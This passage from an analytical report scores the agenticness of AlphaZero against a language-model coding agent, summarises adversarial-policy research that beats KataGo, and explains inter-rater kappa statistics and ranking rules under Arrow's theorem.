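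QUEEN shows how much specialized training can add. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to the network of Leela Chess Zero and trained it with a loop inspired by AlphaZero. The model wrote explanations of the positions after its most promising moves, combined them into a better explanation of the current position, and learned from the result. Seven rounds of this training raised its rating from 1782 to 2697. However, much of its chess knowledge comes from Leela's network, so QUEEN provides little evidence of what a general model can do alone.

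Tool access matters even more. An agent with internet access could play better chess than AlphaZero by downloading Stockfish and copying its moves. An agent without internet access, like the coding agent in the scoring record, could still write an engine. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), the strongest chess engine written with AI coding agents reached about 2096 Elo, and the median engine was between 1400 and 1700.

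A scorer who counts a browser toward directness of impact should also credit the agent with Stockfish's moves here. Morris and colleagues say that capabilities should count, however a system produces them. The score applies to the agent with Stockfish and is not evidence that the language model understands chess, so a comparison of the two ways of playing should exclude engines, as Game Arena does.

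### How to beat a superhuman Go program

AlphaZero constantly meets new situations, because most games soon reach a position that has never occurred before. Its results suggest it handles these extremely well. But its opponents were trying to play good chess, shogi or Go, and an opponent with a different aim can expose weaknesses that never come up in good play.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Much like AlphaZero, KataGo learns by self-play and chooses moves by tree search. The researchers trained an attacker by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. During its search, the attacker could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

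The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against that version.

A second attacker, trained against the protected version, found a deeper flaw. A Go player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

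This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits (simulations per move), which is enough search for KataGo to beat the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but the attack still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the attacker is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs. A single rating such as Elo cannot represent this cycle. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy by studying its games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online without a computer's help.

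A copy of AlphaZero shares KataGo's weakness. Wang and colleagues describe a separate attack on it that won 90% of Go games when the program did not search and 65% when it used 800 visits. They concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so these figures are weaker evidence about AlphaZero at chess.

### What the defenses achieved

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original network's design caused the vulnerability.

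| Defense | Against the known attack | Against a retrained or new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on early passing | Attacker won none of 1,000 games | Attacker won 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2023 version | Attacker won none of 50 games at 32 visits | Attacker won 47% at 4,096 visits |
| The same, December 2023 version | Original attacker never won | Attacker won 65% at 4,096 visits |
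| The same, May 2024 version | Not listed | Attacker won 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Attackers won a few percent of games | Attacker won 81% at 512 visits |
| Vision transformer | Not applicable | Cyclic attacks still worked |

Each defense that targeted a known attack worked against it but did not generalize. After nine rounds of defense, an attacker still won 81% of its games, using less than 5% as much computing as it took to train the defended program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring of stones. To a human the variations look almost alike and are equally easy to stop, but KataGo apparently did not learn the general idea.

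The defenses made KataGo harder to exploit. Searching more helped, and attackers' win rates were generally lower than the original 97%. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause of the vulnerability, because a program that only plays opponents like itself has little reason to explore strange positions.

These results should lower a game agent's adaptability score. The attacks create the kind of unexpected circumstance that Shavit and colleagues describe, and the program usually fails to detect the danger until it is too late. Because its parameters stay fixed during play, it can lose to the same trick in the next game. A person who lost a large ring of stones once would probably watch for the trick afterwards. KataGo improved only when its developers changed its training, so the adaptation came from the training process and the people running it.

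### Language models in unfamiliar situations

Game Arena provides some indirect evidence about adaptability. At chess, the models play about equally well in the opening, where positions are familiar, and differ more later. The weaker models also attempt more illegal moves as a game goes on. A likely reason is that later positions are less common in the text they learned from.

The models nearly always chose the same opening, the Sicilian Defense, which could have hidden how much they relied on memorized moves. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore ran a second competition in which games started from 20 popular openings. The overall ranking was similar, so the stronger models' advantage did not come just from knowing one opening well.

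The poker games came closer to testing adaptation. A model saw the full history of up to 100 hands against the same opponent, including the cards the opponent had held. Its instructions were to start from a theoretically sound strategy and depart from it only to exploit the opponent's habits. GPT-5.2 won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent. But a model can win by playing well from the first hand without learning anything about its opponent. To isolate adaptation, researchers could compare a model's results with and without the history, or in early and later hands.

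Language models can also apply old habits in new situations, as the small model did when it kept fetching a key after researchers had removed the door. Tseng and colleagues list language models, along with Go programs and image classifiers, as systems that fail catastrophically on hostile inputs. It would therefore be unfair to compare KataGo's results against a specially trained attacker with a language model's results in ordinary poker.

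On current evidence, AlphaZero adapts better to new positions in ordinary chess, but a language-model agent can adapt to many more kinds of surprise. If the organizers of a chess tournament changed the venue or introduced a new rule about draws, the agent could read the announcement and adjust its plans. AlphaZero has no input for this information. In Shavit and colleagues' customer-service example, human staff score higher because they can handle requests that nobody anticipated. By that standard, the language-model agent scores higher than AlphaZero, though it handles surprises less reliably than a person.

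### Whether generality is part of agency

Shavit and colleagues treat agenticness as distinct from both generality and performance on a given task. They add that improvements in either may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent in some contexts. This claim is somewhat hard to reconcile with their own definitions.

Suppose a developer turns an expert chess program into one that plays every board game expertly, with the same small amount of supervision. The new program can achieve a wider range of goals in more environments, so its goal complexity and environmental complexity both rise. If its adaptability and independent execution stay the same, it has become more agentic solely because it is more general. Better performance also makes a system more agentic, because independent execution includes how *reliably* the system achieves its goals.

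The claim that generality and agenticness are distinct is still defensible if it means only that they are different concepts. Neither guarantees the other, since a bare language model can discuss almost any subject without being able to act on it, while AlphaZero can play a whole game unaided but do nothing else. However, generality still affects a system's agenticness score, just as the length of a room affects its area.

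Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make generality one of their four properties, mainly because it helps to decide what kind of governance a system needs. A general agent can carry risks from one sector to another and may replace a wider range of workers. These are good reasons to measure generality, but they do not show that it is part of agency. A regulator would also want to know how many people use a system, but gaining users does not make a program more of an agent.

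Breadth is more plausibly part of agency when it helps a system achieve a single goal. Suppose two agents each have to organize a conference. One can only write emails, while the other can also compare hotel prices and repair the registration website. The second can get past obstacles that would stop the first, so it seems more capable *as an agent* even though their goals are identical. If it could also write sonnets, it would be more general, but this would not help it organize the conference.

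Shavit and colleagues count both kinds of breadth. Breadth that helps with one goal falls under environmental complexity, and the range of different goals falls under goal complexity. AlphaZero has little of either, since it has one goal and can only make moves. A language-model agent usually has both, so a scorer who thinks only the first kind belongs to agency should credit it only with the tools and skills its recorded task calls for.

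## Assembling the scorecard and checking it

After scoring each axis separately, a scorer can put the results side by side in a scorecard. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have published one for four systems. Because it includes a game agent and two language models, it is the most direct published comparison of the two kinds of system.

### The four published profiles

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
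|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |

AlphaGo has the lowest score on every axis except autonomy. It affects only a simulated game, has one goal and can play nothing but Go. Its autonomy is only intermediate because people have to run its games.

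Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 partial autonomy because it composes its own answers but needs a person to start each task and check the output. They rate its efficacy E.2 because its answers can influence what people think and decide, but it cannot act online or in the physical world without a person. They rate its goal complexity GC.3 because it responds sensibly to complicated requests, and its generality G.3 because it handles tasks as different as translation and giving advice.

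Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher on autonomy because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision, and higher on efficacy because it can operate a computer and send requests to other software. It reaches GC.4 by coordinating several objectives at once. The Waymo car is ahead on efficacy because it moves among real traffic, where some of its actions are irreversible.

The two language models date from 2022 and 2024, so their rows are a poor guide to current agents. The rows are still useful as reference points for new scores.

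One of the reasons does not quite match its level. GC.3 requires a system to break a complex goal into subgoals, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the reasoning to do this when a request is complex enough. It may be able to do this for simpler requests, which would justify GC.3. A stricter scorer could choose GC.2, the same level as AlphaGo.

### Auditing the AlphaGo row

The row has a small mismatch between its description and its citation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a program that learns from professional games as well as self-play, but they cite the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. Their description fits the earlier AlphaGo, which trained on expert games and beat Lee Sedol in 2016. They also mention human staff who make sure the program follows tournament rules, which fits AlphaGo too, since it is known for its matches against professionals.

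The choice of version does not affect any of the four scores. Both programs play only Go and pursue the same goal, and autonomy on this scale does not depend on how a system learned. The choice would matter on Dung's account, where AlphaGo Zero deserves more credit for relying on its own learning.

The autonomy score is harder to defend. A system at A.3 needs its principal for critical decisions, but AlphaGo chooses every move alone, so A.4 fits at least as well. A scorer should record a range of A.3 to A.4.

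In the published table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores at least as high as AlphaGo on all four axes, but raising AlphaGo's autonomy score one level, to A.4, would put it ahead on that axis. AlphaGo's other doubtful score is E.1, which would become E.3 if mastery of the game counted as control over it.

### A scorecard for late 2026

The scorecard below compares AlphaZero's chess program, as it played in the 2017 match against Stockfish, with Claude Fable 5.2 running in Claude Code. The Claude agent is working on a software project in its user's real files. It has a terminal and internet access, does not need approval for each action, and can ask its user questions. Neither system changes its parameters while it works.

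These scores are a new application of the published definitions, and the researchers who developed the frameworks have not endorsed them. Axes without published levels use a scale from "none" to "very high". Each range covers the readings a careful scorer could defend, and an asterisk marks a score that is the same under all of them.

| Axis | AlphaZero playing chess | Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code |
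|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High to very high: one objective, and a search that compares outcomes | Moderate to high: usually keeps to the task but may drift |
| Goal complexity (levels) | GC.2 to GC.3: one goal, with the higher level only if implied subgoals count | GC.3 to GC.4: writes and orders subgoals but carries them out less reliably |
| Difficulty of goals for a human | Very high\*: beats Stockfish, which no person can do | High to very high: completes long software projects |
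| Range of goals | Very low\*: only wins chess games | High\*: takes on many kinds of work |
| Underspecified means | High to very high: nobody supplies its moves | High\*: chooses its own steps |
| Underspecified goals | None\*: the rules define winning | Moderate to high: infers what users want but may guess when it should ask |
| Lookahead before acting | Very high\*: millions of positions per move | Low to moderate: only the options it reasons through |
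| Length of connected work | Minutes to hours: one game | Under an hour to about a week, depending on the work |
| Starting without a prompt | None\*: waits for an operator | None\*: waits for its user |
| Running without supervision | A.3 to A.4: operators run the event | A.3 to A.4: may need a decision or a password |
| Role left to the user | L5\*: operators can only watch or stop it | L3 to L4: the user answers questions and makes corrections |
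| Relying on its own learning | Low to very high: taught itself, but cannot start by itself | Low to high: learned from human writing, and cannot start by itself |
| Learning during use | None to low: only its moves adapt | None to low: can save notes |
| Efficacy | E.1 to E.3: affects only the game | E.3 to E.4: changes real files and accounts |
| Generality | G.1\*: one game | G.3 to G.4: many domains, perhaps most |
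| Adaptability | Low to high: excellent in normal play, but open to unusual attacks | Moderate to high: handles many kinds of surprise, less reliably |

Much of the evidence for the Claude column comes from similar systems. The banking tests covered Claude Fable 5, an earlier release, and the estimate of a week's work comes from models such as GPT-6 Astra. Most of the experiments on goal drift used models that are now well behind current ones. This is one reason the ranges are wide.

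The range for connected work is especially wide because an agent's time horizon depends on the kind of task. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. An agent with a 40-hour horizon in software would then have a horizon of only 24 to 60 minutes in visual computer use. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

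Those ratios come from older models, and the gap may have narrowed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares models that scored between 79.5% and 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer.

The same comparison is a reason for caution about G.4, which requires success in most domains of human cognitive work. The models scored between 17.9% and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests them on paid freelance projects, so even the best model failed most of the projects. G.4 stays within the range because freelance projects are only a sample of cognitive work, and a model could fail many of them and still be useful in most domains.

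Some rankings are clear even though the scores are ranges. AlphaZero is ahead on lookahead and on how little it leaves to the user, while Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead on range of goals, underspecified goals and generality. No reasonable reading of those definitions reverses the order, as long as the two systems stay as described. If the user turned on manual approval, for example, several of the Claude scores would fall.

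When two systems' ranges overlap, scorers should compare them under the same rule, instead of comparing the top of one range with the bottom of the other. AlphaZero and Claude, for example, both have A.3 to A.4 for running without supervision. If help from operators counts against AlphaZero, then help from the user counts against Claude, and both get A.3. If routine help does not count, AlphaZero gets A.4, while Claude may still get A.3 because its user has to choose between designs. AlphaZero is therefore level or ahead under either rule.

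### Why scorers disagree

Published scores for the same system can differ by more than one level. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (Tallam, 2025) lists AlphaGo as an example of a fully autonomous system, one that "operates independently in dynamic environments". On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, AlphaGo has intermediate autonomy, two levels below full.

Most of this difference comes from the scales. Tallam divides systems into automated, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous, and calls Tesla's Autopilot semi-autonomous because a driver has to supervise it. Nobody supervises AlphaGo's choice of moves, so it counts as fully autonomous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, with six levels, also consider the people who run the event.

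Tallam separately proposes a five-level scale of agency and uses AlphaZero as an example of a low level:

| Level | Kind of system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows fixed rules | Traditional expert systems |
| 1 | Optimizes a given reward | AlphaZero |
| 2 | Changes strategy as conditions shift | None named |
| 3 | Formulates its own goals | AutoGPT, an early language-model agent |
| 4 | Interacts with other agents | CICERO, which plays the negotiation game *Diplomacy* |

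A game agent can thus be fully autonomous and still have little agency, because Tallam measures autonomy by independence from people and agency largely by who sets the goals. Quoting only one of the two ratings would be misleading.

The agency scale also mixes different properties. Levels 1 and 3 describe where a system's goals come from, while level 4 describes its interactions with other agents. AlphaZero competes against another player in every game, so a careful scorer who reads level 4 literally could put it there, above AutoGPT, while another careful scorer could put it three levels lower.

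Two scorers may give a system different scores because they used different scales or scored different versions of it, so both are worth checking before treating the difference as a dispute about the system. If the scale and version match, the difference comes from how the scorers read the definitions or the evidence, and it can be measured.

### Checking a scorecard with a second rater

The check needs two people who work separately from the same scoring record and evidence. Neither should see the other's scores or any published ones, and neither should have built the system being scored. They will know which system it is, since anyone who reads about Monte Carlo tree search and chess will recognize AlphaZero.

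The evidence should include several runs of a language-model agent, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail the next. Lassiter and Bent list a measure of this, *outcome consistency*, which evaluators calculate by repeating each task several times. If two raters watch different runs, their scores could differ even though both are correct.

For every score, the raters should also write down why they did not give the next level up. Presgraves does this on the Autonomous Agency Scale. For each dimension, the rater finds the highest level whose test the evidence meets, quotes the test word for word, describes the evidence, and explains what is missing for the next level. When a company's claims conflict with documented behavior, the rater goes by the behavior.

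The rule makes disagreements much easier to settle. Suppose one rater gives AlphaGo A.3 but not A.4 because people have to start its games. Another gives it A.4 but not A.5 because people have to step in when something breaks. They agree on the facts and disagree only about whether starting a game is a critical decision. They can settle this by deciding whether the recorded task is to win a game or to take part in a tournament.

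Raters may also form a general impression of a system and let it affect every score, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. Someone impressed by a coding agent's week-long project might rate its adaptability too generously. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) treats very similar scores across unrelated dimensions as a warning sign of this. One precaution is to score all the systems on one axis before moving to the next.

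### A worked example of weighted kappa

Suppose two raters have scored ten systems for autonomy. The table shows how many systems received each pair of scores.

| | Rater 2 gives A.2 | Rater 2 gives A.3 | Rater 2 gives A.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 gives A.2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 1 gives A.3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Rater 1 gives A.4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

They agree on eight of the ten systems, but they would agree on some even if they scored at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

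κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of systems on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each level. Rater 1 uses the three levels for 3, 4 and 3 systems, and rater 2 for 2, 4 and 4. So *p*ₑ is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.34, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34), or about 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

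This version treats all disagreements alike, although A.2 against A.4 is a bigger difference than A.2 against A.3. *Weighted kappa* takes the size of the difference into account:

κ_w = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average squared difference between the raters' levels, and *D*ₑ is the average expected by chance. The raters differ by one level on two of the ten systems, so *D*ₒ = 2/10 = 0.2. By chance, they would differ by one level 48% of the time and by two levels 18% of the time. A two-level difference counts four times as much, so *D*ₑ = 0.48 + 4 × 0.18 = 1.2. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.2/1.2, or about 0.83.

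If rater 2 had given A.4 instead of A.3 to the system that rater 1 placed at A.2, plain kappa would still be about 0.70, but weighted kappa would fall to 0.62.

Squaring the differences assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, which nobody has shown for these scales. The raters should therefore choose the weights before they compare scores, as *Beyond Training* (2026) did. Its two raters scored seven items on a four-point scale, agreeing on five and differing by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with weights proportional to the difference, and 0.74 with squared differences. With so few items, changing one rating would move the 0.74 by about 0.13.

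A scorecard for only AlphaZero and Claude Fable 5.2 has just two pairs of scores on each axis. To test the definitions properly, the raters would need to score perhaps a dozen more systems, such as Deep Blue, MuZero, KataGo, Siri and the Waymo car.

Pooling all the axes gives more pairs, but it can inflate the measured agreement. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a pooled weighted kappa of 0.59, higher than the average for its separate dimensions, because differences between the dimensions contributed to the pooled figure. Similarly, two raters who usually score game agents higher on autonomy than on generality would get credit for that shared pattern, even if they disagreed about which agents were more autonomous.

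Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly every system gets the same score. *AgentStripes* (2026) grades how well developers have documented and built their agents, and measures agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa. On whether an agent's instructions were explicit and had a clear owner, 75 of the judges' 76 ratings were the same, yet alpha was 0.00 because ratings that vary so little leave almost no room for agreement beyond chance. On whether tool inputs were specified, where the ratings varied more, alpha was 0.95.

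Raters should therefore publish the raw scores along with kappa. They can also report how often scores fall within one level of each other and whether one side scores consistently higher, which are both measures in *Trace2Eval* (2026). In the worked example, all ten pairs are within one level, but rater 2 is higher in both disagreements. This suggests that rater 2 reads the definitions more generously, which a discussion could correct. The raters should calculate all these figures before that discussion, because afterwards their scores are no longer independent.

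### Published agreement figures

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report no agreement figures for their four profiles. Bent gives four example profiles for a separate framework but calls them "purely illustrative". Presgraves says that agreement between raters on the Autonomous Agency Scale is unknown. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* used a panel of raters but did not keep their individual scores, so nobody can calculate how far they agreed.

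The closest published test is in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025). Three researchers read the source code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a software framework for language-model agents, and scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. The table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Attribute | What the raters judged | Kappa |
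|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Whether the agents' interactions are fixed, bounded or unlimited | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | How often the agents consult a user | 0.65 |
| Environment | How far the system can reach beyond a protected space | 0.60 |
| Observability | Whether people can see what the system is doing | 0.47 |
| Actions | Whether it can only talk, use set tools or run any code | 0.30 |
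| All five | | 0.64 |

Cihon and colleagues attribute the low figure for actions partly to developers who add their own tools or use other frameworks, which makes the code harder to judge. The narrow spread of scores may also have contributed, since the final ratings put eight of the ten applications at the highest level and none at the lowest. For observability, the raters found it hard to distinguish records that help a developer from information that an ordinary user could act on.

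These results suggest that efficacy is the part of the new scorecard that most needs a second rater. Efficacy depends largely on an agent's possible actions and its environment, and raters agreed less on both than on how often an agent consults people. A scorer should therefore expect more disagreement about Claude's E.3 to E.4 than about its L3 to L4.

Agreement can be much higher when the evidence is simpler. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), two researchers sorted 67 developers' survey answers by the level of AI autonomy each developer would accept, and their weighted kappa was 0.94. Classifying written answers about autonomy is easier than judging a system's autonomy from its code, permissions and behavior.

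## Combining the scores into one ranking

To decide which system is more agentic overall, a scorer needs a rule for combining the separate scores into one ranking, and reasonable rules can rank the same systems differently. The four profiles from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are a convenient test case. The last column is the sum of each profile's level numbers, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not calculate.

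| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

### Dominance

One system *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. Dominance is the least controversial basis for a ranking because it needs no weights and no assumption about how far apart the levels are.

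Claude 3.5 Sonnet dominates ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car dominates AlphaGo. Dominance does not rank the other three pairs. The car is ahead of both language models on autonomy and efficacy but behind them on generality. AlphaGo is ahead of ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and behind it on everything else.

Even these few results depend on disputable scores. If AlphaGo gets A.4 for autonomy, as the definitions arguably allow, Claude no longer dominates it. The car still dominates AlphaGo, because it matches AlphaGo on autonomy and scores higher on the other three axes.

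A new axis can have the same effect. If a scorer adds goal-directedness and rates AlphaGo above Claude on it, Claude no longer dominates AlphaGo, whatever AlphaGo's autonomy score is. But adding axes can never create dominance between two systems that each already lead on something. AlphaZero leads Claude Fable 5.2 on lookahead and Claude leads on generality, so neither will dominate the other however many axes a scorer adds.

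Removing an axis can make one system dominate another. Without generality, which Chan and colleagues leave out of their account, the Waymo car dominates all three other systems. AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 are then the only pair left unordered.

### Sums and weights

Adding the levels gives a complete ranking, with the car first and AlphaGo last. But an unweighted sum counts one level of autonomy the same as one level of generality, and a scorer who thinks autonomy is more central to agency will want to give it more weight.

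Let the weights for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality be *a*, *e*, *c* and *g*, which add up to 1. AlphaGo's total is 3*a* + *e* + 2*c* + *g*, and ChatGPT-3.5's is 2*a* + 2*e* + 3*c* + 3*g*. AlphaGo is therefore ahead if

*a* > *e* + *c* + 2*g*

Since *e* + *c* = 1 − *a* − *g*, this is the same as

*a* > (1 + *g*)/2

For AlphaGo to rank higher, autonomy must have more than half of the total weight if generality has none, and more than 60% if generality has 20%. Few people would weight the axes like that. If AlphaGo's autonomy is scored A.4, however, the threshold falls to (1 + *g*)/3, where *g* is generality's share of the total weight. Autonomy then needs more than 40% if generality has 20%.

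The order of the top two systems is easier to reverse. Claude ranks above the car whenever generality has more weight than autonomy and efficacy combined. With weights of 0.15 for autonomy, 0.15 for efficacy, 0.3 for goal complexity and 0.4 for generality, Claude scores 3.3 and the car 3.2.

One cautious approach is to rank a pair only when every reasonable set of weights gives the same order. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) mentions a similar rule from the economist Amartya Sen. If each axis must get between 10% and 40% of the weight, Claude and the car both rank above ChatGPT-3.5, which ranks above AlphaGo. Only the order of Claude and the car remains open, so this approach settles five of the six pairs, compared with three for dominance.

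Equal weights are not neutral either, because a property counts for more if the scorer splits it into more rows. The scorecard for AlphaZero and Claude Fable 5.2 has four rows for different meanings of autonomy and one for generality, so an unweighted sum would count autonomy four times.

### When the numbers are only labels

A deeper problem with weighted sums is that the levels form an ordinal scale. A.4 means more autonomy than A.3, but nobody has shown that the step between them is as large as the step from A.2 to A.3. Any set of increasing numbers would record the same order.

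If a scorer relabels autonomy levels 3, 4 and 5 as 7, 8 and 9, AlphaGo's sum rises from 7 to 11 and passes ChatGPT-3.5's, which stays at 10. If the scorer instead relabels generality levels 3, 4 and 5 as 5, 6 and 7, Claude's sum passes the car's.

| System | Original sum | With autonomy relabeled | With generality relabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo self-driving car | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 13 | 17 | 15 |
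| ChatGPT-3.5 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| AlphaGo | 7 | 11 | 7 |

The order of the systems on each axis is the same in all three columns. The relabeling is also plausible. At A.2 a person has to stay engaged and be ready to take over at any time, while at A.3 the system only needs input on critical decisions. Someone interested in how much human attention a system requires could reasonably think this step is much bigger than the next one.

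*On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* describes the standard rule against averaging ordinal measurements, which goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens in 1946. For example, if an instrument shows only which of two places is hotter, researchers should not compare groups of places by their average readings. The same rule applies to adding levels on agenticness scales.

Some statisticians consider the rule too strict. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that people who rely on Stevens's scale types ignore both long-standing criticisms and later developments in data analysis. Schools average grades, which are arguably ordinal, and the averages can still help predict how students will do later. A sum of agentic levels could be similarly useful if it predicted, say, how often a system causes accidents. But someone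 would have to test that, and until then the car's 14-to-13 lead over Claude means very little.

### Rules that use only the order

A scorer can avoid the relabeling problem by using only the order of the systems on each axis. Under *majority rule*, a system ranks above another if it leads on more axes than it trails on. This puts the Waymo car first, followed by Claude, ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, the same order as the original sums.

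However, majority rule can go in circles. Consider three imaginary systems with the same goal complexity.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot lawnmower | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Online assistant | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Closely supervised factory robot | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The lawnmower beats the assistant on autonomy and efficacy. The assistant beats the factory robot on autonomy and generality. But the factory robot beats the lawnmower on efficacy and generality, so none of the three can come first.

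The *Borda count* avoids circular rankings. A simple version gives a system one point on each axis for every other system that scores lower there. The car gets 9 points, Claude 7, ChatGPT-3.5 4 and AlphaGo 1. Suppose four new chatbots appear with the same profile as ChatGPT-3.5. AlphaGo gains four points, because it scores higher than each of them on autonomy, and ChatGPT-3.5 gains none. AlphaGo now leads ChatGPT-3.5 by 5 points to 4, although neither system has changed. A company could therefore alter the ranking by releasing more chatbots.

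### Arrow's theorem

These failures are examples of a general result. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine voters' rankings of at least three options into one overall ranking. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied the result to scientific theories, with criteria such as simplicity and accuracy in place of voters. The same can be done with systems and axes. Arrow's four conditions then become:

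- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule produces a ranking for any combination of scores.
- *Weak Pareto.* If a system scores higher than another on every axis, it ranks higher overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The overall order of two systems depends only on how each axis orders those two.
- *Non-dictatorship.* No axis gets its way on every pair regardless of the others.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four. Majority rule fails because a circle isn't a ranking, and the Borda count fails independence.

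The proof relies on *decisive* groups of axes. A group is decisive if the overall ranking puts one system above another whenever all the axes in the group do. The four axes together are decisive by weak Pareto. Arrow showed that any decisive group with more than one axis contains a smaller decisive group, so repeating this step leaves a single decisive axis.

To see why, suppose autonomy and efficacy together are decisive, and three systems have these orders:

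| Axis | Order from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | X, Y, Z |
| Efficacy | Z, X, Y |
| Goal complexity and generality | Y, Z, X |

X scores above Y on both autonomy and efficacy, so the rule ranks X above Y overall. If the rule also ranks Z above Y, it follows efficacy against all the other axes. If it doesn't, Y is at least level with Z, so X ranks above Z, and the rule follows autonomy against all the other axes.

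If one axis decides the order of one pair against all the others, it decides the order of every pair. Suppose the combined ranking puts Z above Y because efficacy does, though every other axis puts Y above Z. Now add two systems, P and Q, so that efficacy orders the four as P, Z, Y, Q. Every other axis still puts Y above Z, and also puts P above Z and Y above Q, but can order P and Q either way. By weak Pareto, P ranks above Z and Y above Q. By independence, Z still ranks above Y. P therefore ranks above Q, even if efficacy is the only axis that puts it there. A similar argument covers pairs that include Y or Z, so efficacy is a dictator.

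Majority rule ranks the four published profiles without a cycle, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem rules out only a method that is certain to keep meeting the conditions whatever systems are scored next.

### Ways around the theorem

The simplest way to avoid the problem Arrow's theorem raises is to compare only two systems, such as AlphaZero and Claude Fable 5.2. Okasha points out that majority rule then meets all of Arrow's conditions. But the ranking still depends on how many axes the scorer divides each property into.

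A scorer could also make one axis a dictator and use the others only to break ties. If autonomy comes first and efficacy breaks ties, the order is the Waymo car, Claude, AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5. But then the smallest lead on autonomy outweighs any lead on another axis. Okasha has a similar worry about always preferring the theory that best fits the data, because data contain random errors. Autonomy scores contain errors too, and a mistake of one level could decide the whole ranking.

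Another option is to stop requiring the rule to work for every combination of scores. Hedden and Nebel discuss an argument for this from the philosopher Michael Morreau, who holds that a scientific theory could not have been more or less simple than it is, so a rule need not cover cases where its simplicity is different. Hedden and Nebel reply that we may not know in advance how the options compare, and may want a rule that works however they turn out. This reply is convincing for AI, where new systems often have score profiles that nobody expected.

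The most promising way around the problem is to use more information than the order on each axis. Sen showed that knowing the size of differences within each axis is not enough. A scorer might learn that the step from A.2 to A.3 is three times as large as the step from A.3 to A.4, but would still need to know how either compares with a step in generality. Hedden and Nebel doubt that comparisons across such different properties generally make sense, for example between how courageous and how honest a person is.

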